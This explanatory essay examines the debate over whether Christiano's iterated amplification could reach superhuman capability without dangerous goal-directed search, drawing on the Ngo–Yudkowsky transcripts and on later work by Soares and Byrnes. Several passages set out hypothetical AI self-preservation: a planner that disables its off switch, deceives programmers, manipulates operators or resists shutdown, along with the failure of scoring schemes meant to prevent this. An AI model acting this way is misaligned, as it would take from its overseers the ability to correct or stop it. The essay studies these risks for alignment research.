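# Does superhuman capability in amplified AI systems require goal-directed search?

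## The proposal, the objection and the terms of the dispute

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI system on tasks that no person can do, or even judge, unaided. Paul Christiano, who published much of his work on it while at OpenAI, proposed the method in the mid-2010s as a way to get very capable AI without writing down a goal for the AI to pursue. The system's capability is supposed to come from many small pieces of reasoning, each of a kind that a trusted human could carry out. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, doubted that this could work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of them, argued that work far beyond human ability requires a powerful search for actions that bring about chosen outcomes. On this view, an amplified system could do such work only if its small pieces of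 reasoning added up to such a search, and it would then have the dangers of that search.

### One cycle of amplification

Training a model requires a way to score what it does, called a signal. A program can supply one for a game of Go, and a person can supply one by labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the main technical paper on amplification, gives the design of a city's transit system as a case where nobody can supply a signal soon, because evidence of how well the system has served the city takes about ten years to arrive. In such cases developers use something easy to measure instead, such as user satisfaction, and a model that maximises reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Amplification takes its signal from questions small enough for a person to handle.

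Suppose a client asks which of two flats to rent. A human, call her Anna, has to answer, and she can consult several copies of the current model. She splits the question into three:

- What will each flat cost per month, bills included?
- How long is the journey to work from each?
- Does either lease contain a clause that could cause trouble?

Each copy sees only its own question and the papers that go with it. According to their answers, the first flat is £80 a month cheaper, its commute is 25 minutes longer, and its lease lets the landlord end the tenancy at a month's notice. Anna weighs these and recommends the second flat. This step, in which a person and several copies of a model work together on one question, is called amplification. In the next step, distillation, the model trains on the original question paired with Anna's final answer, along with many other such pairs, until it can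 give answers of that quality in one step. In the next cycle, Anna can give the model the whole question of which flat to choose as one part of a larger question, such as whether the client should take a job in another city.

Christiano and his co-authors work through a larger example with the same structure, a choice between two transit designs, which they split into questions about usefulness, cost and possible risks. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much risk is acceptable, and they hope the model will learn these as it learns the facts.

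With H for the human and A for the model, one cycle is

A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)),

the line at the centre of Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. At the outset the model's answers are noise, Anna ignores them, and the model learns only what she can do alone. Once it can give simple answers, she can build slightly better ones out of them, and so on upward. The margin can be small. Ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one still give the model something to learn from.

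Distillation is used because answering the full tree of questions would take too much work. If every question splits into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the tree contains 88,573 questions, and each further level roughly triples that number. With distillation, Anna splits questions at only one level, and the model answers the resulting subquestions in place of the levels below.

Cotra compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then learns to predict the improved choice. The rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no outside score, so the standard for a good answer is implicit in how Anna splits questions and combines the replies.

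The model can learn from the amplified system by copying its answers or by trying to earn high ratings from it as a judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats the copying approach, called imitative amplification, as probably the most straightforward version. Christiano said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, that he normally pictured distillation as learning to do well on a reward that the overseer defines. The choice matters later because training on ratings favours any answer that scores well, including one that fools the judge, while copying favours only answers that resemble the amplified system's.

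The model doesn't keep the tree in either version. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to find its own way of solving the problem, perhaps by treating it as a whole. They count this as a strength, because solving the parts separately can be very inefficient. An obvious concern is that the learned method could contain an inner optimizer, meaning a goal-directed search that arises inside a trained model without anyone programming it.

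The experiments in the 2018 paper mainly tested the loop. They used five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-coded routine in Anna's place. One puzzle was to apply a given shuffle of 64 items many times. To apply it 2*k* times, the routine calls the model to apply it *k* times, then calls it again to apply it *k* more times. The model learned almost as fast as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting routine, whereas direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples. So the loop can improve a model without being given correct answers to the hard questions. As the paper acknowledges, puzzles with a known decomposition don't show whether people can split up real-world problems in this way. MIRI's doubts are about those real-world problems.

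### HCH and the hope for safety

In January 2016, Christiano described an ideal version of the proposal, with no resource limits or training errors. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another, without end. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky had suggested. Nobody can build HCH, but it helps separate two easily confused questions, whether an unlimited tree of human-sized answers could do what an arbitrarily capable AI could do, and whether a trained model would behave like the tree.

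Christiano's hope for safety rests on where a machine's goals come from. In *Implicit consequentialism* (2016), he argued that a machine that does exactly what its user would tell it to do pursues goals only if the user does. All the planning depends on the user's own reasoning, and there is no risk of specifying the machine's goals wrongly because nobody has to specify them.

Cotra's summary extends this to the tree by a kind of induction. The first model learns to copy a trusted person, using narrow methods that leave little room for novel behaviour. Every copy inside the amplified system then acts as that person would, so one can hope that the system shares the person's aims, and that the next model, which learns from the system, shares them too. According to *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the induction requires that neither distillation nor amplification introduce misaligned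 optimisation. It also requires that at least some people, given enough assistants, memory and time, be able to solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. This last condition is very demanding, and in 2018 nobody had shown that it holds.

Christiano admitted that this kind of safety has a drawback. He wrote in Arbital's *Act based agents* that systems that act as their users would want have only as much foresight as the users (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them on AI alignment). This helps make the systems robust, but it means that users must be roughly the intellectual peers of the systems they use, which they are meant to become with help from other systems of the same kind. He noted that a more guarded human makes HCH less capable and more likely to reflect that human's interests. He also qualified his argument about the user's head by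 warning that a system like this may be optimising internally, which is the starting point of MIRI's objection.

### Goal-directed search

Yudkowsky calls this ingredient "consequentialism". In ethics, that word means the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, but Yudkowsky uses it for a way of choosing actions and makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. "Goal-directed search" is therefore a less confusing term. A paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with a worthless aim, searches in this sense but has no ethics, and a person who rejects the ethical theory still searches when working out which train will get them to the airport.

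Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* defines the term as doing X because the system forecasts that X will lead to an outcome Y that it prefers. This requires a set of options, a forecast of each option's outcome, a ranking of outcomes, and a rule that picks the option whose forecast outcome ranks highest. If *f*(*a*) is the predicted outcome of action *a*, and *U* scores outcomes, the system picks the *a* that maximizes *U*(*f*(*a*)), or the expected score when outcomes are uncertain.

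A chess program that looks many moves ahead meets the definition, but only within chess. People can also search across domains. In Arbital's example, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which pays for a rental car, which gets someone to the supermarket for milk. An AI that could link events this way across many domains would be searching over the real world, which is the kind of search that worries MIRI.

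Other processes get similar results without forecasting. Natural selection produced the spider's web without any model of flies, and a program trained on the video game Pong may only be repeating moves that won before. Arbital calls such processes pseudoconsequentialist. The difference shows when circumstances change, as when human genes did not adjust at once to birth control. For a trained network, the distinction can be hard to draw from behaviour alone, because a large enough stock of moves that worked before can look like foresight.

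On Yudkowsky's account, the danger follows from the definition. Resisting shutdown, building further agents and deceiving the programmers are useful steps toward a great many goals, so a system that searches well and understands its surroundings will tend to find them. Blocking one harmful strategy often leaves a very similar one available. Amplification seems to offer a way to avoid the problem, but Arbital notes that an AI which imitates a human planner must represent the planning somewhere inside itself. Yudkowsky called removing the search a deeper and stranger problem than it looks, though he did not call every attempt hopeless.

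### The objection in numbered form

For Yudkowsky, a pivotal act is an action that uses an early powerful AI to stop others from building a catastrophic one. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term more broadly, as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The candidates it lists include uploading human researchers and running them at high speed.

The bar is peculiar as well as high. Arbital's list of things that fall short includes curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A feat can be historic, then, and still not be pivotal, if it leaves others as free as before to build a catastrophic AI. The objection concerns pivotal acts:

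1. A pivotal act needs plans beyond human reach.
2. Finding such plans is strong goal-directed search.
3. Strong goal-directed search is dangerous wherever it runs.
4. Splitting the work into small steps does not remove the search.

An amplified system is therefore either too weak for a pivotal act or unsafe.

This form of the argument is a reconstruction, since Yudkowsky made the points in separate exchanges. In 2021 he asked readers not to present any one of his replies as the main argument. He supported premise 1 by arguing that if people could perform such an act without superhuman help, they could do it now, and he knew of no such act. For premise 2, he argued that planning is search, whatever carries it out.

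The argument is valid only if "search" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, and its meaning can easily shift between them. A chess engine searches far more strongly than any person and threatens nobody. Premise 3 must refer to a search over real-world plans, including plans that act on people and computers. If some pivotal act required only a strong search in a narrow field, premise 2 could be true and the conclusion would still not follow.

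"Wherever it runs" covers several places in an amplified system. Anna searches, but Christiano accepts this because everyone has agreed to trust her. The pattern of questions and answers might carry out a search that no single worker in the tree understands. The distilled model might also contain a search. Where training rewards high ratings, the training process searches for models that earn them. Christiano replies that one can divide a search into proposals and checks and keep each part safe, which disputes both premise 3 and premise 4.

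The two sides have found it hardest to make progress on premise 4. In the 2019 interview, Christiano said MIRI would probably argue that amplification had just pushed the core difficulty around. He did not accept that there was a core difficulty of the kind MIRI had in mind. A small example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the public announcement of the method, illustrates the disagreement. A person splits the defence of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The first two subtasks are smaller than the original task, but the third may not be, because whoever works on it needs to understand both of the others at once.

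Different kinds of evidence bear on different premises. Assessing premise 1 requires examining each candidate deed to see whether it would be enough and what it would take to plan. Evidence on premise 2 comes from theory and from game-playing programs, in which researchers can switch off the look-ahead and measure how much weaker the program plays. Studies of trained networks bear on both premise 2 and premise 4, since distillation could recreate inside the model a search that had been spread out by splitting up the task. The most direct test of premise 4 is to have people or language models divide up a task under tight limits, though success is weak evidence if one good worker could have solved the problem alone. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are most informative about premise 3, because developers trained many of them on outcomes and then observed their behavior.

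### The exchanges, 2017 to 2022

The two sides began far apart. By mid-2017 Christiano put the chance that his overall approach could work at something like 50-50, and he described MIRI's answer to the same question as "obviously not". The main public exchanges and documents are these:

- **February 2017.** MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) pointed to a post on why its researchers and Christiano were pursuing different directions, and to Jessica Taylor's account of the reasons behind MIRI's own programme.
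- **October 2017.** Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017).
- **March to May 2018.** Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of amplification, which appeared with Christiano's replies set into the text.
- **October 2018.** Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei released their technical paper, and OpenAI its announcement.
- **September to December 2021.** Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo in chat channels that MIRI had set up. Christiano and others joined later, and MIRI published the transcripts from November.
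- **February and June 2022.** A further Ngo–Yudkowsky transcript, on scientific reasoning and pivotal acts, came out in February. In June Yudkowsky published a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, and Christiano answered with a list of agreements and disagreements.

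## The argument that planning is search, whatever carries it out

On 5 September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether people could build an AI that understands the world far better than they do but is much less of an agent. Ngo thought prediction and the pursuit of goals seemed like separate skills, and that a system trained mostly to predict might never learn to pursue goals. They discussed this question in two long sessions moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky later said that he had said little about the subject until people started arguing with him about it.

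He began by describing a kind of problem. There is a set of possible inputs, a function that turns each input into a result, and another function that gives each result a score. Solving the problem means finding an input whose result scores high. With *x* for the input, *R* for the result function and *S* for the score, the task is to

choose *x* to maximise *S*(*R*(*x*)).

The input could be a sequence of muscle movements, a string of DNA letters or the text of a plan. Yudkowsky chose such bare terms because he thought people took "consequentialism" to mean only the formal model they had seen in a textbook, and so failed to recognise it elsewhere.

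The formula resembles Arbital's *U*(*f*(*a*)), but *f* is a forecast that the system makes, while *R* is what the input actually leads to, whether or not anyone forecasts it. This makes premise 2 of the objection much easier to defend. A plan that works is an *x* for which *S*(*R*(*x*)) is high, and such plans are so rare among possible plans that some process must have selected it. But premise 3 becomes harder to defend, because the danger now has to follow from the high score alone, however the process works.

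### The rule book and the cat

Ngo suggested that following rules might come as naturally to a mind as pursuing results. An agent trained on a lot of data that rewarded obedience might come to hold obedience about as firmly as people hold their survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied that a book of regulations is much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer because the world is complicated, and even a simple goal therefore requires complicated behaviour. An agent that observes the world and does its own search can work out that behaviour when it needs it. A rule book has to list it all in advance, in entries of the form "if you observe this, do that", and a list that fitted the world would be unmanageably long.

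A courier in a city with 30 bridges, any of which may be closed on a given morning, faces 2³⁰ possible patterns of closure, a little over a billion. A complete rule book would need an entry for each, whereas a courier with a map only has to compare routes. A single rule, "take the open bridge that leaves the shortest journey", could replace the book, but the courier would still have to search to follow it, by predicting where each bridge leads and scoring the results.

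Ngo accepted the point and said his original claim had been far too general. He still thought obedience might be as natural a high-level aim as making paperclips. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who was following the chat, added that people prefer rule-followers because they are easier to reason about, and are willing to accept less competence in return.

Amplification works like the planner, because Anna has no rule book and decides how to split each question when it arrives. As a result, the tree can handle an unforeseen bridge closure, but nobody can tell in advance what it will recommend.

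In the second session, on 8 September, Ngo used the brain as an example. He said that the way the visual cortex recognises objects looks like pattern matching rather than a search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, but pointed out that no animal is only a visual cortex. Ngo then asked whether the search in a cat happens somewhere between seeing the mouse and moving the limbs.

Yudkowsky replied that the whole cat catches mice from many starting positions, which to him made it a "baby consequentialist", but that it is hard to point to where the search is. As far as he knew, cats don't imagine possible futures and choose among them. Evolution built the cat's brain, and each caught or missed mouse adjusts small pieces all over it, which later react by something like looking up a pattern. None of these pieces needs to search, and they all push the cat towards catching the mouse because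 the same successes and failures shaped them. It would be wrong to inspect every neuron, find no search, and conclude that nothing in the cat was steering, and Yudkowsky called this a dangerous way to reason.

The same warning applies to amplification, with workers in place of neurons. A company might ask a tree of workers how to win a council vote on a wind farm. One worker lists the undecided councillors, another works out what each of them fears, a third drafts letters that address those fears, and a fourth ranks the drafts by how likely the reader is to vote yes. An auditor who reads the transcripts one at a time sees only these separate tasks, but together the four workers have searched for the letters most likely to win each councillor's vote. The ranking takes no account of whether the letters are true.

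Yudkowsky's own account of the cat shows a limit of the analogy. He said that the visual cortex lies outside the mouse-catching loop to the extent that missing a mouse doesn't alter it. By that test, human workers who answer small questions honestly are outside the loop too, because losing the vote doesn't change how they answer. Their answers fit together because of how someone split the question, and that split is written down. If distillation works by copying, the model learns from the amplified system's answers and never from the vote. Developers who instead trained the workers on the results of votes would be building something much more like the cat. So an auditor can't infer from harmless parts that the whole is harmless, but an auditor who also knows what shaped the parts is in a better position than someone examining neurons.

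### The time machine

Yudkowsky had for years told people to picture a paperclip maximiser as a faulty time machine rather than a mind. The machine emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The picture grew out of an unpublished story he wrote in 2002 and 2003, in which only self-consistent time loops can occur. In the story, the loop kills the people who built the machine, though nobody plans their deaths. If they had lived, they would have prevented the trip on which the loop depended, so no consistent history has them surviving.

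This carries over to paperclips. Suppose one output leads to 1,000 paperclips, but with a 10 per cent chance that the operators become alarmed and shut the factory before it makes any. Its expected score is 900. A second output does the same but also disables the off switch, so its expected score is 1,000. The time machine emits the second because it leads to more paperclips. The machine has no fear of shutdown and no beliefs about the operators. Yudkowsky's point was that the second output leads to more paperclips however the machine works, because that is a fact about the world.

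No AI could do everything a time machine could. For example, it couldn't know which ticket would win a truly random lottery. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently advanced AI would still not miss a strategy that people can see. If people can think of a way to get a certain number of paperclips, they should expect the AI to get at least that many. People can also see the strategy of disabling the off switch, so by this argument the AI would not miss it either.

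However, the thought experiment assumes that the machine maximises paperclips, which puts it at odds with its operators from the start, and that it chooses the best of all its possible outputs. A committee that adopts the plan most likely to work from twenty written by its members is also choosing *x* to maximise *S*(*R*(*x*)), but only over those twenty plans, so it won't choose a plan that involves disabling something unless a member has written one.

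Ngo asked why a strong search should not be limited or constrained in some way. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that a pattern that helps with all of them is easier to stumble on than a separate solution to each, so training pushed far enough will tend to find the general pattern first. He compared this to building a system that drives red cars. Its makers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they would have trouble making it very good at driving red cars and unable to drive blue ones.

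Yudkowsky called this a default. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI for such tasks "will need" a general search, he objected that very little is necessary across all possible designs, and that he was talking about what people would manage to build first. Shah (2022), summarising the debate in a newsletter, likewise based the argument on which way of getting powerful plans is simplest. Amplification is a deliberate attempt to build something other than the default. It restricts the candidates to what human-like workers propose, so the red-car argument applies to it only if training the workers brings back the unrestricted search.

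### Plans that nobody carries out

Ngo next proposed an AI that makes plans and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky asked what criterion the AI would use to choose which plans to show people, and what protection the people would add. If an AI designs a molecular machine, having a person retype the DNA sequence into an email to the laboratory is hardly safer than letting the AI send it.

Ngo returned to the visual cortex and asked why, if it can recognise objects without pursuing an outcome, a planning system couldn't produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky thought this was impossible, like asking for water that isn't wet. He argued that a plan is a path from the present to a chosen outcome, so a machine that produces good plans is producing things that steer toward outcomes. He located the danger in "the work you're trying to do", however it gets done. Even a time machine that doesn't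 think could do that work, and its output would still be a plan.

Ngo allowed for all of this in his reply. He described a planner that takes in a situation and a goal and returns a plan that would reach the goal, and he supposed that someone gives it a hypothetical situation. Such a planner reasons about outcomes without trying to bring any about, much as a grandmaster can solve a newspaper chess puzzle without trying to beat anyone. In a later summary, he said that a consequentialist needs problem-solving skills and also has to use them to choose its own actions.

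Yudkowsky granted that this was a coherent thing to build and noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He gave three reasons for worrying. Training on hypothetical problems might not produce a system that cares only about hypothetical problems, just as selection for offspring did not produce people who care only about having offspring. A plan that would kill or corrupt its readers in the imagined situation might do the same to real readers. And describing the actual world to the planner as its next hypothetical would turn it into the dangerous system without any change inside it. When Soares noted that some readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it, Yudkowsky agreed but said that a single line of code would remove the difference.

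Someone has to write that line, though, so the last worry is about what careless or malicious people might do with a planner. That is a serious problem, but a different one from a planner that works against its operators. In an amplified system, Anna reads the plan and decides whether anyone acts on it. Keeping to Ngo's distinction therefore gives operators real protection, provided that reading the plan is itself safe.

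Ngo thought that training might secure this as well, perhaps by tilting a planner to spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. He thought limiting the output to a short, broad description might also help. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1 per cent of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. The share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought. As for short plans, he said he could safely write a program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He thought the danger grew with the work needed to find a plan that people couldn't have found themselves.

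He also rejected the division behind the percentages. An AI need not sort its thinking into a part people consider good and a part they consider bad, since for scoring purposes both are just outputs that lead to results.

Effort is a poor measure for Ngo's purposes as well. A security engineer may spend most of the day working out how to break into the company's own systems, which makes the company safer. A better measure is whether a plan's score goes up when the operators lose control or believe something false. Training a planner on people's feedback can cause this, as Ngo pointed out, because it also rewards plans that only look good.

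### From a plan that works to a planner that resists

After the second session, Soares explained more fully in his notes how a plan could be dangerous whatever its source. He imagined a start-up plan that would make its founder rich almost every time anyone followed it, whatever rivals did. It would have to contain very good methods for spotting competitors, finding their psychological weak points and exploiting them. Such a document would be alarming even if it had fallen from the sky. The methods that keep the plan on course make it powerful, and they would work for almost any goal.

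Soares linked this to consistency. Suppose a trader buys something for five apples on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday, and then swaps the oranges for four apples, ending up one apple short. A plan full of such steps defeats itself, and removing them makes the plan look as if one set of preferences governed all of it. Soares compared a consistent plan to a laser, in which all the light moves in step. To hit a distant target, the laser must refocus in fog and correct for mirrors. In this analogy, shutting an AI down is like fog and redirecting it is like a mirror, so operators who want to do either are asking for a plan that corrects for every disturbance except the ones they cause. Yudkowsky called it a good analogy.

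Suppose a planner scores 100 for finishing its task, and its operators want it to stop if they press a button. If being stopped scores 0, plans that keep the operators away from the button score higher, and if it scores 120, plans that provoke them into pressing it do. Scoring both outcomes at 100 removes both incentives but leaves the planner with no reason to keep the button working. Yudkowsky reported that a roomful of people at a workshop spent several days proposing systems that would accept shutdown without steering people into shutting them down, and that every proposal failed.

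If an agent scores final outcomes and acts on those scores, it needs little more to go from steering towards an outcome to resisting anyone who would prevent it. A written plan needs a further assumption, because it contains corrections only for the obstacles its maker wanted to overcome. An architect's schedule may allow for late steel, bad weather and a strike, and so steer very reliably towards a finished building, without containing anything to stop the client from cancelling. We would expect it to contain such a thing only if the architect still wanted the building finished after the client had changed their mind. Most architects don't, because they work for the client. In HCH, every copy of Hugh would judge plans by what Hugh wants, which includes being able to change his mind.

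The theorems about consistency can't settle this. As Soares noted, they imply that an effective plan aims at some outcome, but not which one. A plan beyond human reach steers strongly almost by definition. It is a further claim that the process behind the plan works against its operators, and that depends on how far the scores produced by training depart from what the operators want. Yudkowsky makes this claim and cites evolution, in which hard optimisation for one thing produced creatures that want many others. But HCH gets its scores from Hugh, so the claim counts against amplification only through the trained models that stand in for him.

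More broadly, Ngo doubted whether *S*(*R*(*x*)) describes real systems closely enough to support any of these conclusions. In a third session, he and Yudkowsky argued over whether Yudkowsky trusted the abstraction too much. Ngo cited the precedent of recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI will grow powerful by redesigning itself. Yudkowsky had stressed this idea in a 2008 debate, but AI capabilities then grew enormously through larger training runs without it. Yudkowsky answered that his argument had been right about its own subject, and that something more boring had happened first. Ngo replied that if someone had warned people in 2008 of a surprising revolution in AI, they should have trusted the argument less, and that the same caution applied now. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, his write-up of the debate, begins from the fact that AIs had solved several grand challenges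 while being far less general than people had expected such AIs to be.

Ngo also asked what expected utility theory, the mathematical account of choice behind the formula, had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky gave the everyday examples that people want some things more than others, and that someone whom a regulation stops from making money looks for a way around it. Ngo found these too obvious to favour the theory over its rivals. He had also cited the human instinct not to kill, which people don't experience as a means to anything. Yudkowsky attributed this to a defect in how people reflect on their own goal-seeking, not to a departure from goal-seeking.

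If the theory covers both the schemer and the person who simply refuses to kill, it needs some other observation that could count against it. Yudkowsky made a prediction that researchers can check. He predicted that a large network trained until it solves many novel problems will, by default, multiply the value of each outcome by its likelihood and use the product to divide limited resources between competing plans. He added that he would have been far more categorical about a claim in thermodynamics.

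### Blenders, novels and alien drives

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander later asked Yudkowsky how he could tell that a system was pursuing an outcome. Alexander suggested that GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, surely had the goal of imitating text, since it did so very consistently. They discussed a blender, which may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. If it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, opened the refrigerator and blended the apples inside, and did this in several different houses, Yudkowsky would say that it had something like that goal. GPT-2 very probably fails this test. AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, passes it within Go, and Yudkowsky rated programs of that type as more consequentialist than people are most of the time, because they rely so heavily on explicit search.

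This fits the narrower reading of premise 3, which covers only searches over real-world plans. Yudkowsky said AlphaGo is a weak consequentialist because it is consequentialist about something weak, namely positions on a board. He also described conditions under which training might make a general AI do what its developers wanted. The training environment would have to match the real one exactly, nothing the AI did in training could harm anyone, the score would have to capture everything the developers cared about, and the AI could not go above human level. He knew of no task that met these conditions and would also save the world from other AGIs.

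The blender test is also practical because it doesn't require looking inside the system. An experimenter can put obstacles in an amplified system's way, including interference from its operators, and see whether it still reaches the same outcome.

Soares made a broader claim based on the same test in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (Soares, 2023). AIs at the time were poor at large, unfamiliar engineering projects and at writing long series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. They also didn't seem to want much. Soares argued that if "wanting" an outcome means reaching it from many starting points despite obstacles, these were more or less the same fact. Unexpected problems come up in long tasks, so an AI that completes them must be good at finding its way back to a target. He wrote that imagining success at such tasks without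 more wanting was imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise", though he admitted that the point seemed almost tautological to him.

Critics responded to the tautology in the comments on Soares's post. One denied that success at long tasks implies wants at all. Another objection was that if a language model gives good advice on how to get X despite obstacles, and someone connects it to tools that let it act, then it wants X by Soares's definition. But the user picked X and can pick Y tomorrow. On this view, the case for AI risk needs wants that people cannot set so easily. A defender agreed that such a model would be very safe, but replied that it would still count as wanting things.

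Both sides can be right about this. If they are, Soares's definition supports premise 2 but not premise 3. For premise 3, he relied on a separate expectation that an AI good enough at answering hard and varied questions would probably have goals of its own, and that "answer questions" was unlikely to be the main one. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of the standard arguments for catastrophe, also separates goal-directedness from consequentialist planning. It defines goal-directedness by internal coherence and flexible behaviour.

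The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen gives a more exact version of premise 2. He once believed that a lightly fine-tuned language model would stay a safe simulator of human text, but in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* he explains that he had not properly considered what useful superhuman capability requires. In his view, the algorithm must contain some model of why certain actions lead to certain outcomes. An amplified system could spell out this model across many workers' answers, where people could check it. Distillation would then put the model inside a network, where people could no longer check it.

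Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses where a bad score would come from, which the time machine example took for granted. According to *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, they worry that AIs have alien drives, and that these drives lead to catastrophe once the systems become more powerful or meet unfamiliar inputs. The essay takes this worry seriously but finds it less troubling than they do, especially for AIs of intermediate ability. Developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term aims people would be happy to see optimised extremely hard, because a safe AI need not have long-term aims of that kind.

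### Preferences that are only partly about outcomes

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI designed like the human brain, developed this possibility in *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025). He expects future AI to be ruthless unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough. But he distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action, or long after it, from preferences that can also depend on what happens along the way. The first kind brings both power and danger. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to have some preferences of the first kind, and sees no reason it couldn't have others too. He originally described Yudkowsky as expecting a pure consequentialist by default, but after a commenter objected, he added a note that he might be misreading Yudkowsky.

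The formula allows for both kinds. If *R*(*x*) is the final state of the world, *S* can reward only the outcome. If *R*(*x*) is the whole history, *S* can also reward keeping a promise along the way. In discussion of the essay, Byrnes gave the example of an AI that wants a certain person to end up with power. It might do best to lock the person up somewhere safe, gather all the power it can and hand it over later. That plan wouldn't work for an AI that wants the person to hold power continuously.

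If a score can depend on whole histories, any behaviour maximises some score, such as one that gives 1 to the history the behaviour produces and 0 to every other. The formula alone therefore implies nothing about shutdown or deception. Predictions about those require a score that depends mostly on later states of the world.

Byrnes considers three reasons to expect scores of that sort. One is that pure consequentialists would outcompete the rest. He replies that an AI only needs to be consequentialist enough to get established first and keep rivals from arising. He is confident that the equivalent of a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could do this, even though von Neumann was not a pure consequentialist. Yudkowsky had suggested the opposite trend, saying that human departures from the ideal planner start to diminish at von Neumann's level.

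Another proposed reason is that an AI's preferences about outcomes would override its other preferences as it reflected on them. Byrnes thinks this is probably wrong, or at least overstated. A person who sincerely wants to be a good friend applies all their intelligence to it and doesn't look for loopholes. A fair objection is that an AI averse to killing might build a successor without that aversion, since the AI itself wouldn't be killing anyone. A preference that people remain continuously in control is less vulnerable to this problem, because it is about the world and so gives the AI a reason to pass it on to a successor.

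Byrnes takes the argument from training most seriously. Training selects for high reward, and in the limit the models with the highest reward pursue it by any means. For the brain-like systems he expects, he thinks this points to something "real and scary", because developers usually base rewards on outward behaviour and its results. He hopes other kinds of reward can avoid this problem, as he believes those in the human brain do by building in compassion, but nobody yet knows how to write them.

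Christiano's proposal depends on the same choice. Rewarding workers for how a plan turned out would make the scores favour results, while training each step to match what a trusted person would do makes them also reflect conduct along the way. An amplified system trained the second way could pursue an outcome firmly and still give higher scores to plans that keep its operators in control throughout. How much it could achieve under that restriction would depend on the task.

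## Which powerful tasks might need only limited search

The objection to amplification depends on whether pivotal acts require a dangerous amount of search. If some pivotal act requires less, an amplified system could perform it safely even if Yudkowsky is right about strong planners. In September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a series of increasingly difficult tasks, from recognising patterns to engineering machines out of molecules, and Yudkowsky conceded a good deal about the easier ones.

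### Why the bar is high

Yudkowsky's case for premise 1 starts from an expectation that he and Ngo discuss in the transcript of their first session. He expects that once developers can build general AI and scale it to dangerous levels, there will be at best three months to two years in which only a few groups have it. He thinks one of those groups must use that time to stop everyone else from building a version that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that designs self-replicating molecular machines, which then melt all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He uses this example to show roughly how much power such an act requires, but he isn't proposing it, and he said he had a different act in mind for which the AI would be easier to align.

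Ngo suggested two gentler acts. One was to monitor every advanced AI project well enough that the United States and China could work together without either fearing a secret race. The other was to produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that would scare the main decision-makers into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky replied that governments wouldn't accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that AI would contribute little to it anyway. He classed sufficiently compelling arguments as superhuman manipulation, which he considered just about the worst domain to try to align. That is a fair description of an AI that picks its words for their effect on ministers, but a poor one of a repeatable experiment in which a model deceives its developers, which persuades people because they can check it.

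The fact that people can't do a task now also doesn't show that it needs plans beyond human reach. They may only lack the time or the workers. Running uploaded researchers at high speed, one of Arbital's candidates, would make human thought faster but not deeper. Yudkowsky said he couldn't think of anything that somebody just barely smarter than a human could do to change the situation, apart from building a friendly AI, but amplification would instead supply a very large number of ordinary thinkers working fast.

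### Patterns and proofs

Pattern recognition is the least demanding candidate. Ngo thought that people pursue goals because of emotions and reward signals that evolution built into them, and that a system without these would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky didn't dispute that such a system might be safe. He said that if supreme pattern recognition alone could accomplish a pivotal act, it would obviously become the prime direction for research. He didn't extend this view to text prediction, because a model that predicts the writing of people who reason deeply may have to learn their reasoning.

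Proving theorems takes some search, since mathematicians prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. Yudkowsky thought this search could run in an outer program, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. A network would suggest promising steps and the outer program would try them. If a proof has 30 steps with 20 possible moves at each, there are about 10³⁹ sequences, far too many for any computer to try. If the network narrows the choice to two moves at each step, about a billion remain, which is manageable. Neither the network nor the search has to represent anything outside mathematics, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the result regardless of how persuasive it is.

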